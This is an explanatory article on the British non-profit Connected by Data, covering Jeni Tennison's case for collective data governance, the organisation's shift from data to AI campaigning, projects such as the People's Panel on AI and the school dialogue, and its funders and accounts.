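# Connected by Data: its founding, history and funding under Jeni Tennison

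## Why Jeni Tennison founded Connected by Data

Connected by Data is a small British non-profit that campaigns for communities to have a say in decisions about data and artificial intelligence (AI). Jeni Tennison, a data specialist and former chief executive of the Open Data Institute, founded it in March 2022 with a fellowship from the Shuttleworth Foundation. A later funder, the Mohn Westlake Foundation, gives the same date and origin. According to its *Annual Report 2025–26*, the team runs public deliberations, trains trade union officers, advises government departments and brings campaign groups together. Tennison planned for the organisation to last three to five years. *Why we're winding up in 2027* (Tennison, 2026), published in March 2026, explains why it would close the following year. It was still publishing in late November 2026, when it released *AI and trust in relational public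 services* (2026), a post about people who expect a human reply and receive one from a machine.

Tennison came to the subject as a technologist, with a doctorate in AI from the University of Nottingham. Wikipedia's *Jeni Tennison* dates the doctorate to 1999 and gives its subject as collaborative ontology development, in which a group builds a formal vocabulary for a field of knowledge. She then worked as an independent consultant and became technical architect and lead developer of legislation.gov.uk, the website that publishes UK law. According to Creative Commons' *Jeni Tennison*, she joined the Open Data Institute (ODI) as technical director in 2012, became chief executive in 2016 and moved to vice-president in 2020. She left at the end of 2021, by her own account in Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2022-23*. These dates fit the nine years of service given on the ODI's *Jeni Tennison*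 page.

The Open Data Institute (ODI) is a non-profit that works with companies and governments to make data more open and its handling more trustworthy. Its co-founders are Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, and Nigel Shadbolt (Open Data Institute, *Summit 2021*, 2021), who had supervised Tennison's doctorate. Tennison told DataIQ, for *The most influential people in data and AI*, that the ODI mostly helped other organisations improve how they handle data. Campaigning is different work, and she found it easier to start a new organisation. In *Weeknotes*, her public work diary, Tennison (2022) wrote in May 2022 that at the ODI she had had to consider the expectations of founders, funders and a team she had not chosen. In the new organisation she could speak her mind, but she noticed that its goals were so close to her own that any discussion of them was also a discussion of her.

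### The case for deciding together

Data governance means deciding how organisations collect, process, use and share data. Collective data governance means making those decisions jointly with the groups they affect, instead of leaving them to each person's consent. Two weeks after the launch, Tennison (2022) gave examples in *We need a more collective approach to data governance*. They included laws that parliaments pass about data, such as the duty to fill in a census every ten years, and ethics boards that decide which researchers may see health records. She also listed citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear evidence and give a considered view, and newer bodies such as data trusts and data cooperatives. People would keep some individual choices, within limits they had helped to set.

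In *Why this?*, the launch post of 1 March 2022, Tennison gave three arguments for this. The first was that companies process data about many people together, so one person's choice affects others. Her example was Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained data on Facebook users through an online quiz. The people who took the quiz gave permission, but Facebook also allowed them to share data about friends and relatives who had not taken it.

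A believer in individual control can argue that Facebook should never have let one user hand over another's data, and that a stronger personal right would have stopped it. Tennison's less dramatic examples are harder to answer that way. Other people's viewing habits shape what Netflix recommends, and a DNA sample from one relative reveals something about the rest of the family. In the March article Tennison added lending. Banks used to look mainly at the applicant's own record, but lenders now predict what applicants will do from what similar people have done. Someone who withholds all their personal data is still subject to a rule that the lender drew from other people's data. Here she relied on the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, who argues in *A relational theory of data governance* that the biggest technology companies collect data chiefly to learn about populations, and that individual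 rights therefore cannot represent the interests at stake.

Tennison also argued in the launch post that harm from data falls most heavily on people who are already marginalised, and that the person harmed often cannot detect it. For example, a customer sees one insurance price, and any bias shows only when somebody compares the prices that different groups receive.

That is a good reason to study harm at the level of groups, but a weaker reason to let the groups decide, since a regulator with access to the prices could make the same comparison. Jonathan Smith, the new advocacy and campaign director, pressed Tennison on this in his first week, at a strategy day in May 2022, asking how collective governance would stop unfair personalised pricing. Her reply, which she recorded in her diary that week, was more careful than the launch post. She argued that some problems appear only at the level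 of a group and need a remedy at that level, and that a collective body can take the time and gather the knowledge that individuals lack. She also argued that deciding what price is "fair" is a matter of judgement, so the decision should belong to the people who live with it and not to the company that profits from it. The argument about fairness is the strongest, because it raises the one problem that a competent regulator could not address alone.

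Finally, Tennison argued that society had already tried individual consent and that it had failed. People say they value privacy but keep using services that invade it, a gap known as the "privacy paradox". Tennison blamed the complexity of modern data processing, the lack of alternative services, and companies that design on-screen choices to get the answer they want, while some commentators blame ignorance or clumsy tools. She had recently set up an email account and had to choose which of Google's "smart features" to switch on. She admitted that she could not work out what her choice would mean for the people she wrote to, or for Google's hold on the market. Few people can give informed consent to such a setting if a former head of the ODI cannot. She cited *The Myth of Individual Control*, a 2021 paper by Jacob Leon Kröger, Otto Hans-Martin Lutz and Stefan Ullrich, which classifies the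 obstacles and concludes that friendlier settings would not remove them.

Her favourite comparison was with food. People may choose to lick a bowl of raw cookie dough, but the law keeps plastic out of their vegetable balls, so nobody has to test for it at home. This is a good argument against leaving everything to consent, but a weaker one for public participation, because food safety depends mostly on inspectors and scientists. A year later the team was more specific about what it wanted beyond ordinary regulation. In Connected by Data's *Global Digital Compact Consultation* (2023), a submission to the United Nations, its researchers asked for governance that considers collective interests, answers to the people affected and involves them directly, weighs evidence carefully, and has real power over what organisations do.

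### The appeal of owning your data

Tennison contrasted her view with the popular idea that people should own the data about them and decide who may use it, perhaps for a price. That idea gained support after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The musician will.i.am and the *Financial Times* called for it. Renate Samson and Anna Scott, writing for the ODI while Tennison ran it, also named the former chancellor George Osborne as a supporter.

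Data ownership has real attractions. People already say "my data", and Samson and Scott saw this as a healthy sign that people recognise how much the data matters to them. The members of the public they spoke to cared a great deal about data, and many were tired of having so little control over it. Ownership also doesn't require people to trust a committee. Tennison acknowledged that people like privacy controls, even ones they never use, because they doubt that anyone else will decide in their interest. Companies also grow rich on data that the public supplies, and a property right might return some of the proceeds. The Open Data Institute listed midata and the Open Banking Standard, two British initiatives to help consumers see and move the data that companies hold about them, among the contexts in which people were exploring ownership. But some of the appeal comes from vagueness. White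 observes in *We need to talk about digital ownership* that people who talk about owning data often mean quite different things and would do better to name the rights they want.

The main objection to data ownership is that data is seldom about one person. A record of a friendship involves at least two people, and it is not clear which of them could sell it. Tennison had already made this point in a discussion paper for the government's new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which called both the ownership proposals and existing data protection law "hyper-individualistic" (Tennison, 2018). At that time she proposed a more coherent framework of data rights, with proper enforcement. By 2022 she wanted shared decisions, which is a larger demand. The launch post also made the practical complaints that the language of ownership draws investment into personal data stores and that a market in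 personal data makes privacy a luxury for those who can afford not to sell.

Others shared Tennison's doubts about the word "ownership". The British Academy's *Data ownership, rights and controls* reports on a seminar convened by two national academies and a trade body. The seminar concluded that "data ownership" may be an unsuitable term, since data does not behave like goods that people own and exchange. Participants preferred to talk about rights and controls, and to consider society's point of view alongside the individual's. Their conclusion supports Tennison's criticism, but it is not an endorsement of citizens' juries.

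### From a gap to a campaign

Specialists had already discussed much of this. *Ownership or rights* (2020), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a data and AI research body, reported on a panel the institute had held on the same question. Academics and think tanks argued for public participation in data governance, Tennison wrote in the foreword to the 2022-23 annual report, but "no one was campaigning to make it happen". When she drew up her plans in late 2021, governments had just used sensitive data about health, travel and finances to manage the Covid pandemic, and the public value of such data was a current political issue. Tennison recalled thinking that the evidence already existed and that a campaign could bring it into policy and practice.

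The claim that nobody campaigned is Tennison's own judgement, and it makes sense only as a claim about campaigning for participation in data governance. Digital rights groups such as the Open Rights Group were already active on data law. Some organisations had also already used participatory methods to govern data, and the Connected by Data team found 48 such cases in its first year.

The launch post listed three things that were missing: a story as catchy as "you own your data", legal obligations, and practical techniques for organisations, from citizens' juries for governments to cheap surveys for small firms. Tennison acknowledged that the participatory exercises she supported "lack teeth". Without legal obligations, a company can convene a citizens' jury and ignore its advice, especially where following it would cost money. In its 2023 submission to the UN, Connected by Data said that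 data holders had never adopted the conclusions of many such exercises, and that organisations had overruled their own advisory boards.

In Connected by Data's *Strategic roadmap 2022-2023*, the plan for the first year, each missing thing became a goal with a test attached.

| Missing at the launch | Goal | Main work planned for 2022–23 | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compelling narratives | Change the narrative | A messaging guide, three original stories, about two responses to the news each month | Journalists ask the team for comment |
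| Practical techniques | Change organisational practice | A register of examples, at least five detailed case studies, at least two pilots | The team influences participatory data governance in at least one organisation |
| Legal obligations | Change public policy | Lobbying on the reform of UK data protection law, with groundwork in Europe and Africa | The UK's new Data Protection Act enables or encourages collective data governance |

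A few phone calls from reporters would satisfy one of these tests, while another required an Act of Parliament. By Tennison's own reasoning, the law mattered most because the techniques would stay optional without it, but it was also what a few part-time staff could least control.

Tennison proposed a specific change to UK data protection law. The law lets an organisation use personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the individual's interest in privacy, and the organisation does the weighing itself. Under her proposal, the organisation could also count the interests of communities and society, but it would have to include community representatives in the weighing and publish how it reached the result.

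The team spent its first months working out what it meant to be a campaign. Tim Davies, the research director, thought it should act as a "bridge". After the May strategy day, Davies (2022) reported in *Weeknotes* that there was plenty of good thinking and experiment, and some appetite among policymakers, but too few people were testing the ideas, translating them and explaining how to do things differently. This is a milder diagnosis than Tennison's, and it implies different work, because connecting people requires the trust of everyone involved, while campaigning may antagonise some of them. The *Theory of change* (2022), completed in August, included both roles. It describes an approach "rooted in advocacy and campaigning", on the grounds that policy and practice would not shift until the public story did, and gives staff the task of connecting technologists, researchers, policymakers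 and grassroots groups. For practical experience, they would first approach organisations likely to welcome them, such as cooperatives, charities and frontline public services.

The campaign aimed its publicity more at people with influence than at the communities it spoke for. Jonathan Smith's *Creative Brief* (2022), written that October to commission a short video and graphics, lists the main audiences as politicians and their advisers, journalists without technical expertise, and people in technology firms and charities. Smith wanted to move them away from the view that data is a personal possession and that privacy is the only thing at stake. Material for the general public, for use in workshops, was optional.

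Deciding whom to influence was harder. At the strategy day, the team asked who had the power to change how organisations govern data. Chief data officers could act immediately if they wanted to. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, could push them, but a government department sets the regulator's powers, European law and international bodies shape what that department does, and a handful of American companies decide how much any of it matters in practice. Tennison concluded that no single body held the power. She liked the idea of a time-limited campaign, but she had money for only one year and had not yet worked out what success would look like after five.

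## How the work moved from data to AI

AI was part of Connected by Data's case from the start. Tennison wrote in the March 2022 launch post that "data and AI are not working for us at the moment". OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content on request) familiar to the public, almost nine months later. Jonathan Smith's creative brief, finished the month before ChatGPT's release, also referred to the "collective impacts of data and AI". At that time, staff mostly used "AI" to mean automated decision-making, in which software uses data to set a price, rank job applicants or suspend a driver.

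The official wording changed later, and much less than the projects did. In its report for 2022–23, Connected by Data gave its vision as communities having a powerful say "in decisions about data". In the *Annual Report 2024–25*, the phrase is "decisions about data and AI". The mission statement kept its original words, "collective and open data governance", which Connected by Data repeated in its 2025–26 report.

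### A data bill and workers' stories

Connected by Data's main campaign in its first year concerned the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (DPDI Bill), a Conservative government proposal to change UK data protection law. Tennison (2022) argued in a September briefing note, *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, that the Bill would weaken existing safeguards. She wanted amendments that would cover the collective risks of data processing, give more power to people affected by automated decisions, and improve transparency and redress. Staff ran workshops for civil society groups (charities, unions and campaigners) in September 2022 and March 2023, and set up regular calls and a Signal messaging group. According to the Mohn Westlake Foundation, the organisation also aimed to influence party manifestos for the next general election.

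In December 2022 the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones hosted and chaired an event in Parliament for the campaign. *Ensuring people have a say in future data governance* (Freeguard, 2023) lists the event's subjects as automated decision-making, data at work and data in schools. Work and schools were also the organisation's main AI topics three years later.

Connected by Data had already given Parliament its views on AI in written evidence to a committee inquiry, dated November 2022. It argued that UK law protects "data subjects", the people whose data an organisation holds, but neglects "decision subjects", the people a decision affects. A system may hold little or no data about someone and still determine whether they get a loan. The team also doubted that keeping a "human in the loop" limits harm, citing research that it does not. It objected that the DPDI Bill would permit algorithmic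 decisions unless someone had found them risky, and argued that the law should permit them only where someone had shown them to be safe.

The team asked for affected people to have the right to take part in developing and governing AI systems, and for civil society groups to be able to complain on a community's behalf. It proposed that existing regulators oversee AI in their own sectors, and that an independent body reporting to Parliament, perhaps the National Audit Office, oversee the government's use of it. The evidence does not cover generative AI. The team applied Tennison's argument about data, that one person's rights cannot protect a group, to AI with little change.

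The workers' stories that staff collected that year also concerned both data and AI. *Our Data Stories* featured an Amazon warehouse worker, a Royal Mail postal worker and an Uber driver, Alexandru Iftimie, who described never knowing when the company might "deactivate" him. Connected by Data reported that journalists, trade unions and the Equality and Human Rights Commission had used the collection.

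Other work that year was about data in the ordinary sense. Staff found 48 examples of participatory data governance and wrote up seven in detail, two more than the plan required. They also evaluated a public deliberation on the use of court records and helped organise a data day in Gloucestershire for 150 people.

### ChatGPT and the People's Panel

Looking back in March 2026, Tennison treated ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as the moment the subject changed. Her original plans had focused on sensitive data of the kind governments used during Covid. After the release, the pressing arguments were about the data companies use to train generative AI and the technology's effects on creative and other workers. In 2021 she had thought the evidence was already there, but by 2026, she wrote, there was very little hard evidence about anything, and people disagreed widely about what to do.

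Her account is right about public attention but overstates how sharp the break was, since the evidence to Parliament came before the change. The new arguments about training data suited her less well than those about jobs, because they are largely about copyright, which is a form of ownership, and she had spent years arguing that ownership is the wrong way to think about data. The arguments about jobs suited her better because workers already have collective bodies to speak for them.

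Connected by Data's first large project on AI was the People's Panel on AI, which came a year after ChatGPT. It organised the panel to follow two events held in the same week of November 2023. One was the first AI Safety Summit, held by the UK government, where governments and companies discussed the risks of the most advanced models. The other was the AI Fringe, a separate set of events meant to bring in a wider range of people.

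The panel had 12 members from across England. Hopkins Van Mil, a company that runs public dialogues, facilitated the discussions. Its *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023) explains that the Sortition Foundation, which recruits people for such exercises, selected the members by lottery. Twelve people are too few to measure public opinion, but a lottery prevents the organisers from picking people who already agree with them.

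Members of the People's Panel on AI spent the week attending Fringe events, questioning experts and comparing what they heard with their own lives. On 2 November, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023), the panel began with sessions on AI and the future of work, then moved to another venue to deliberate and watch a recording of the summit's closing session. The next day members presented their recommendations to government, industry, academia and civil society. Davies (2023) reported in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* that the first was a global governing body for AI. Another was a continued national conversation on AI.

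Nobody at the summit had to respond to the panel, the weakness in such exercises that Tennison had identified at the launch. The panel had more effect on later projects of the same kind. The research programme Public Voices in AI commissioned Connected by Data to run a six-member advisory panel, which gave its views to researchers and finished with an event in Parliament in March 2025. In April 2026 the Let's Talk AI campaign began a national effort to teach people about AI, and Margaret, a member of the 2023 panel, featured in its launch. That is some progress towards the national conversation, though no global governing body exists.

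### The network and the DPDI Bill

The informal group formed around the DPDI Bill grew into the Data and AI Civil Society Network. By early 2025 it had more than 100 participants, including trade unions, Big Brother Watch, the Open Rights Group, the consumer body Which?, the children's charity NSPCC and the Church of England. Members shared intelligence and wrote joint briefings. Officials attended too, including the person appointed to write the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and staff of the Information Commissioner's Office.

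Connected by Data said in its 2024–25 report that campaigning by the network "helped to prevent a regressive law" from passing. The more direct cause was the general election of July 2024. The Conservative government called it earlier than expected, while the Bill was still going through Parliament, and unfinished bills lapse when Parliament dissolves. The network helped only if its pressure slowed the Bill enough to leave it unfinished when the election was called, or discouraged ministers from rushing it through in the final days. Either is possible, but Connected by Data identified no delay or amendment in the report that the network had caused.

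The network may have had more influence on Labour's replacement bill, which left out what Connected by Data considered the most regressive parts of the old one, though Labour may have made those cuts for its own reasons. A working group from the network briefed parliamentarians on the rest. Defeating the old bill was also a smaller achievement than staff had aimed for in 2022, when they wanted an Act that would encourage collective data governance.

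The team concluded from this period that national legislation was hard to influence and that international agreement had become harder to reach, as the US and UK showed when they declined to sign the communiqué of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. But schools, hospitals and workplaces were still deciding how to use AI, and the team thought a small organisation might have some effect there.

### Unions and researchers

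Unions were a natural place to start, because public sector workers are among the most unionised in Britain and many would both use AI and be managed by it. With TUC Cymru, the Welsh arm of the Trades Union Congress, staff wrote a toolkit on how public bodies and unions can work together when those bodies buy AI, which the Welsh Local Government Association recommended. Staff also advised TUC Cymru on standards for the use of AI to manage workers, and the Welsh Government formally adopted those standards in December 2024. This is one of the clearer policy results in the record, although the organisation was one adviser among several parties.

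The Communication Workers Union (CWU) took part in five months of workshops, where representatives learned to identify and negotiate over the effects of AI on telecoms, technology and financial services staff. The following year the union ran its own workshops with the material and held an AI action week in March 2026. A separate programme for five grassroots campaigns went less well. The early election disrupted the timetable, and by the end many of the groups had not launched their campaigns or won anything.

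While writing a 2024 report with the ISWE Foundation on five ways to give citizens around the world a say in AI governance, staff noticed gaps in the evidence and little contact between researchers. They therefore helped to organise the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium (PAIRS), first held in Paris in February 2025, just before the AI summit. It drew 120 submissions and more than 800 registrations for its online and in-person events. Speakers ranged from campaigners who want people to resist AI to companies that use public deliberation in their AI work.

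### Students and the school standards

In September 2025 the organisation's board concluded that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were "not the place to focus energies", partly because the "bubble" was likely to burst, according to the minutes (Macaulay, 2025, *Governance Board*). Since then, AI agents built on LLMs have become able to finish many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The forecast of a burst bubble looks poor, but the decision did not depend on it. The board thought the team could still achieve a lot by working on particular uses of AI that matter to people, such as in schools and fraud detection. Many of those uses rely on LLMs anyway, and within two months staff were asking schoolchildren about them.

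That project, *Generative AI in Education: Have Your Say*, grew out of a workshop with the Department for Education in July 2025. More than 1,000 students in 23 settings across England, from Year 6 (ages 10 and 11) to Year 13, took part in over 50 sessions between 1 November and 15 December. Teachers ran the sessions using a "workshop in a box". Davies explains in *Generative AI in Education* that students heard about the benefits and problems of AI, voted on which tools they liked best and least, and responded to short statements on Pol.is, an online platform where participants vote on one another's views. The students started with ten statements that the team had written with the department, and added their own.

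Nearly all groups agreed that somebody should officially check AI tools before schools use them, even if that meant waiting for the latest models. Half of the groups disagreed that students should sometimes have to use AI, while 39% agreed. Students preferred human teachers and markers, even if AI might be faster or fairer, although some of the youngest liked the idea of a tutor that "can't get mad at you". A notable minority wanted a ban or very limited use.

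The Department for Education published updated safety standards for generative AI products in schools on 19 January 2026, with new sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Davies (2026) pointed to the overlap between the standards and what students had asked for. A comparison of the students' views with the department's *Generative AI* (2026) supports this, with one large exception.

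| What students wanted | What the January 2026 standards require |
|---|---|
| AI that encourages step-by-step learning instead of giving answers | Products give hints first, and a full solution only after a genuine attempt |
| No AI that pretends to have feelings | Products avoid phrases such as "I think", and names or avatars that suggest a person, except in limited roleplay |
| Daily limits on use (suggested by some) | Products set time limits that pupils cannot bypass |
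| No conversations with AI tutors about friendships or family problems | Products avoid prompting personal conversations and direct distressed pupils to human help |
| Official approval before classroom use | Suppliers are responsible for assurance |

The overlap between the students' views and the standards does not prove that the students influenced them. Connected by Data claimed in its 2025–26 report that the results "directly shaped" the standards, and quoted a Department for Education official, Fay Skevington, who agreed that students' views had "directly informed" them. In the department's own account, the students played a smaller part. Slides in its *Generative AI in Education* (2026) list the school dialogues alongside expert interviews and a literature review, and place student views next to the new standards.

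The education secretary, Bridget Phillipson, launched the standards. In *Education Secretary speech at UK AI for Education Summit*, she cited more than a thousand young people in support of keeping human teachers. But she relied on experts and research to justify the new rules on human-like AI, and for the rules on mental health she mentioned high-profile cases linking chatbots to self-harm. She did not name Connected by Data, and the standards contain no reference to the dialogue.

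The long, detailed standards came out only five weeks after the dialogue ended, a period that included Christmas, so the dialogue may have had limited influence on them. Officials had also helped write the opening statements, so some of the agreement may reflect concerns they already had. The students were probably one influence among several, and their support made the new rules easier to defend, which is still more than most public consultations achieve.

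The department has moved only slightly on official approval, the students' most widely shared demand. It is considering a consultation on a certification scheme, according to Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education*. Davies wants students as well as officials to have a say in whether a product is ready.

The dialogue produced least on data, the organisation's original subject. Most groups opposed giving educational AI nearly unlimited data, but they were unsure whether schools should wait until developers had settled every privacy problem. Some students took "personal data" to mean a name and address and didn't think of their past work and marks. Yet the new standards require products to record how long each pupil uses them and to flag signs of emotional dependence. In early 2026 staff completed another project for the department, on what students and others think of such monitoring.

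From September 2025, Connected by Data and the TUC ran a separate programme of seven sessions for 18 national officers from nine education unions, which represent teachers, lecturers, school leaders, teaching assistants, administrative staff and educational psychologists. The unions produced a joint statement calling for educators to have a say in decisions about AI and educational technology.

### Government, New Delhi and Geneva

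Data projects continued throughout. In the summer of 2025, staff helped tenants of Peabody, a housing association, comment on a data strategy that covers more than 220,000 residents. That autumn, the Office for Statistics Regulation published a toolkit on involving the public in official statistics, based on a workshop with the team.

In central government, the team focused on influencing the Government Digital Service (GDS), which develops digital services and standards. Its goal for 2025–26 was for GDS to invest in involving the public, workers and civil society. Connected by Data reported a joint workshop, changes to a draft ethics framework and a new Slack channel for interested officials. These steps are useful but hardly amount to an investment. It also reported that Tennison had become chair of the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel. This may give her more influence than the workshop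 did, but it does not give the public a say in decisions.

PAIRS returned in February 2026, online and in New Delhi, alongside the India AI Impact Summit. It featured more than 90 studies and projects, and over 250 people took part. Of the 27 who returned an evaluation form, 92% said they had found ideas they could apply in their work, though such a small group may have been mostly enthusiasts.

In July 2026 the team addressed a less sympathetic audience when it ran a booth with other non-profits and researchers at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva. The booth promoted a "Citizens' Track", a formal place for the public in the United Nations' talks on AI. Connected by Data's *Reflections from an Expo Booth* (2026) reports that staff met many people they would not otherwise have reached, but few of the government and UN representatives they had hoped to meet. It also reports that some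 visitors thought "voice" meant audio technology, and a few believed the booth was selling a tool to track people's citizenship status.

By November 2026 Tennison was writing about AI with hardly any reference to data governance. In a post that Connected by Data published that month, she described complaining to a conference that had listed her as a speaker without asking. She received a polished apology, realised AI had written it, and stopped trusting the organisers. She was interested in people who receive AI's output without having chosen to, such as a prisoner whose probation officer uses AI to take notes. She cited studies in which people rated AI-written replies as better and more attentive than human ones, but generally still chose to hear from a human.

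## Who paid for it, and how much

Grants made up about 87% of Connected by Data's income between February 2022 and March 2025, and nearly all the rest came from commissioned projects. The first grant came from the Shuttleworth Foundation, which was founded by the South African software entrepreneur Mark Shuttleworth and backed individuals with ideas for social change.

### The fellowship and its early end

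The Shuttleworth Foundation gave each fellow a grant for a year of their time, at a rate based on what they would have earned elsewhere, plus $275,000 a year for their project. Mladiinfo, a website of opportunities for young people, listed these terms for the call that closed in November 2020, about a year before Tennison drew up her plans.

According to ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, earlier fellows could get $250,000 a year in project money by pitching projects to the foundation. The Communication Initiative also described a rule that fellows put in some of their own money and the foundation matched it at least tenfold, so $10,000 from a fellow would bring in $100,000 or more. These conditions may have been dropped by the time Tennison applied. The award lasted one year and could be renewed, which fits her remark in May 2022 that she had money for only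 one year.

Tennison's fellowship began in the first week of March 2022. In a diary entry published that week (Connected by Data, 2022), she wrote that she was "a bit intimidated" by the other fellows, whose work was more practical than hers. One collected data on gun violence in Brazil, and another was shipping tourniquets to Ukraine.

According to Connected by Data's *About us* page, the fellowship funded Tennison's time and contributed $275,000 (about £220,000 at the time) to the organisation up to February 2024. The figure is puzzling because the 2020 call offered as much for a single year, and Tennison was a fellow for two. Connected by Data also reported £640,000 in unrestricted grants, which it could spend on anything within its purposes, over its first two financial years. The $275,000 and a £100,000 grant from the Mohn Westlake Foundation account for only half of that. Perhaps the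 $275,000 covers one year of project money, or perhaps Tennison's pay went through the company's books as a grant.

Tennison wrote in March 2026 that the foundation would normally have funded a fellow for three years, but her funding ended after two because the foundation closed. The closure was expected, since she had already described hers as "one of the final fellowships" in the first annual report. In December 2023 she called the money a "luxury" that would stop at the end of February. A third year on the 2020 terms would have brought another $275,000, about half of what Connected by Data received from all sources in 2024/25.

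### Raising money without a track record

Tennison described two obstacles to funding a new organisation. Some funders want evidence of impact and good governance, such as audited accounts, before they give anything. Connected by Data had no such evidence, so she relied on funders who knew her work at the ODI. Many funders also limit the share of an organisation's income that they will provide, probably so that it can survive if they stop. A new organisation has so little income that a limited share of it does not pay for staff.

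A large grant can help a new organisation raise more money from other funders, as an invented example shows. Suppose every funder will give at most a quarter of what an organisation received the year before. A new non-profit that earned £20,000 from consulting could get £5,000 from each, so it would need 40 funders to raise £200,000. If someone first gives it £200,000 without conditions, its income for the year is £220,000. Each funder could then give up to £55,000 the next year, and four of them could together give more than the original £200,000.

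A restricted grant, which the recipient must spend on a named project, would raise the ceiling just as much. But staff could not freely spend it on writing applications, keeping accounts and meeting funders, and without that work they might never find the other four. The help is also temporary, because the organisation's income falls when the large grant ends, which lowers the ceiling again.

By its first annual report, Connected by Data had gone from one funder to eight and had £500,000 lined up for 2023/24. Tennison attributed this growth to the Shuttleworth money and to funders who were willing to stretch their rules. The Mohn Westlake Foundation, for example, gave £100,000, which equalled almost a third of the organisation's income in its first financial year. Funders who insisted on audited accounts would not have had them even for the year to March 2024, since Companies House, the UK's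 register of companies, lists that year's accounts as unaudited.

### The later funders

Most of the later grants were for specific purposes. The Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust supported the campaign on the DPDI Bill. The Omidyar Network and Luminate, both funded by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, paid for events and the programme with grassroots campaigns. According to Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2023–24*, staff used the Omidyar money to run a series of online discussions and six workshops on subjects from media narratives to school technology. The Ford Foundation paid for the programme with education unions. The ISWE Foundation, Connected by Data's partner on the 2024 report about global citizen participation, paid for help with its own fundraising.

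| Funder | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttleworth Foundation | $275,000, plus Tennison's time | March 2022 to February 2024 | Unrestricted |
| Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust | No figure given | 2022–23 | Campaigning on the DPDI Bill and convening civil society groups |
| Mohn Westlake Foundation (first grant) | £100,000 | One year, around 2022–23 | Unrestricted |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 | 18 months, including 2023–24 | Discussions and workshops |
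| Luminate | $140,000 | One year, 2024–25 | Community campaigns on data |
| Mohn Westlake Foundation (second grant) | £125,000 | One year, 2025 | Data and AI in the public sector |
| Ford Foundation | No figure given | 2025–26 | Programme for education unions |
| ISWE Foundation | No figure given | 2025–26 | Fundraising plan for a Global Citizens' Assembly on AI |

The table lists two Mohn Westlake Foundation grants because the foundation almost certainly made two, worth £225,000 together. Its *Giving communities a say in decisions about data* gives the amount at the top as £125,000 for one year, 2025, but the text below describes an unrestricted grant of £100,000. An earlier page, which lists goals for 2022–23, describes only the £100,000 grant. The foundation almost certainly kept the old text when it updated the amount. Connected by Data probably treated the second grant as restricted,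 since it describes the money as being for work on the public sector and reported only £74,000 in unrestricted grants for 2024/25.

Several other organisations supported single projects. The Mozilla Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery and the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public backed the People's Panel on AI. By 2025 Connected by Data had a certified "US Equivalency Determination", a finding that a foreign organisation is equivalent to an American public charity. This makes it easier for American foundations to fund it.

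### Paid work

Commissioned work was a smaller source of income. Justice Lab paid for the evaluation of the deliberation on court records. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation, which is separate from the Reform Trust, paid for research on organisations it might work with on inequality. The Open Government Partnership, an international alliance of governments and civil society groups, commissioned a survey of who was running participatory projects on digital governance. Public Voices in AI was another client.

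The Department for Education agreed to pay Connected by Data £20,000, or £24,000 with VAT, for the school dialogue of autumn 2025. The contract was for a "creative engagement toolkit" and ran from 1 October 2025 to 1 February 2026. The department chose Connected by Data through a limited competition, which the rules allow for contracts this small. More than 1,000 students took part, so the fee came to less than £20 a student before VAT.

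The fee did not cover the whole cost of the dialogue, which Connected by Data described as "part subsidised" by the department. The rest probably came from grants. If so, charitable funders helped pay for a consultation that the government then used to support its own standards.

### What the accounts show

Connected by Data summarised its accounts in its annual reports. The figures for the first three financial years, in thousands of pounds, are below.

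| | 2022/23 | 2023/24 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 325 | 611 | 446 |
| Unrestricted grants | 264 | 376 | 74 |
| Restricted grants | 15 | 186 | 285 |
| Sales | 46 | 38 | 87 |
| Costs | 315 | 604 | 438 |
| Staff costs (included in costs) | 255 | 508 | 335 |
| Reserves at year end | 10 | 17 | 23 |
| Accrued income for the next year | 500 | 224 | 238 |
| Unrestricted grants as a share of income | 81% | 62% | 17% |

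The first column covers nearly 14 months, from the company's incorporation on 5 February 2022 to 31 March 2023, so growth in the second year was somewhat faster than it looks. The three kinds of income for 2023/24 add up to £600,000, £11,000 short of the total. The total is probably right and the breakdown is probably missing some minor income, because total income minus costs matches the rise in reserves. There is no column for 2025/26 because that year's annual report has asterisks where the totals should be.

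After the Shuttleworth money ended, income fell by about a quarter and staff costs fell by a third. The mix of income changed more than the total. Unrestricted grants dropped from £376,000 to £74,000 in a single year, while restricted grants and sales both grew. Tennison and her colleagues could decide how to use about four-fifths of the income in the first year, but about a sixth two years later.

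The unrestricted grant made projects like the Data and AI Civil Society Network possible. In her December 2023 diary, Tennison recalled that she had first brought the groups together mostly to fill a gap in the sector. She had not expected it to do much for Connected by Data's own campaign. Few project funders would have paid for such a network, at least before it had worked. By 2025–26 staff could give the network only light administrative support, although its Signal group had grown to more than 140 members. The *Data Policy Digest*, a newsletter with 740 subscribers, stopped when its grant ended.

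According to Macaulay's minutes of the board meeting on 24 September 2025, no current funding was aimed at campaigning for public involvement or changing the story about data. Those were the reasons the organisation was founded.

Still, the fall from 81% to 17% probably overstates the loss of freedom. Some restricted grants were broad, and Emily Macaulay, the head of delivery and operations, praised funders who had supported a programme and let the team take opportunities as they came up. Tennison had also expected project funding to have some benefit. At the end of 2023 she thought that the small, part-time team had taken on too many strands of work, and that having to deliver on projects would force it to choose among them.

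Connected by Data passed on a significant part of its grants to collaborators in 2025–26. It also helped arrange £21,000 in bursaries and expenses for people attending the PAIRS symposium in New Delhi.

### Cash and the end date

Connected by Data never built up large reserves. The £23,000 it held in March 2025 would have covered less than three weeks of costs at that year's rate. A difficult period for fundraising followed, and the board thanked staff for being flexible about their working hours, which had allowed the organisation to continue.

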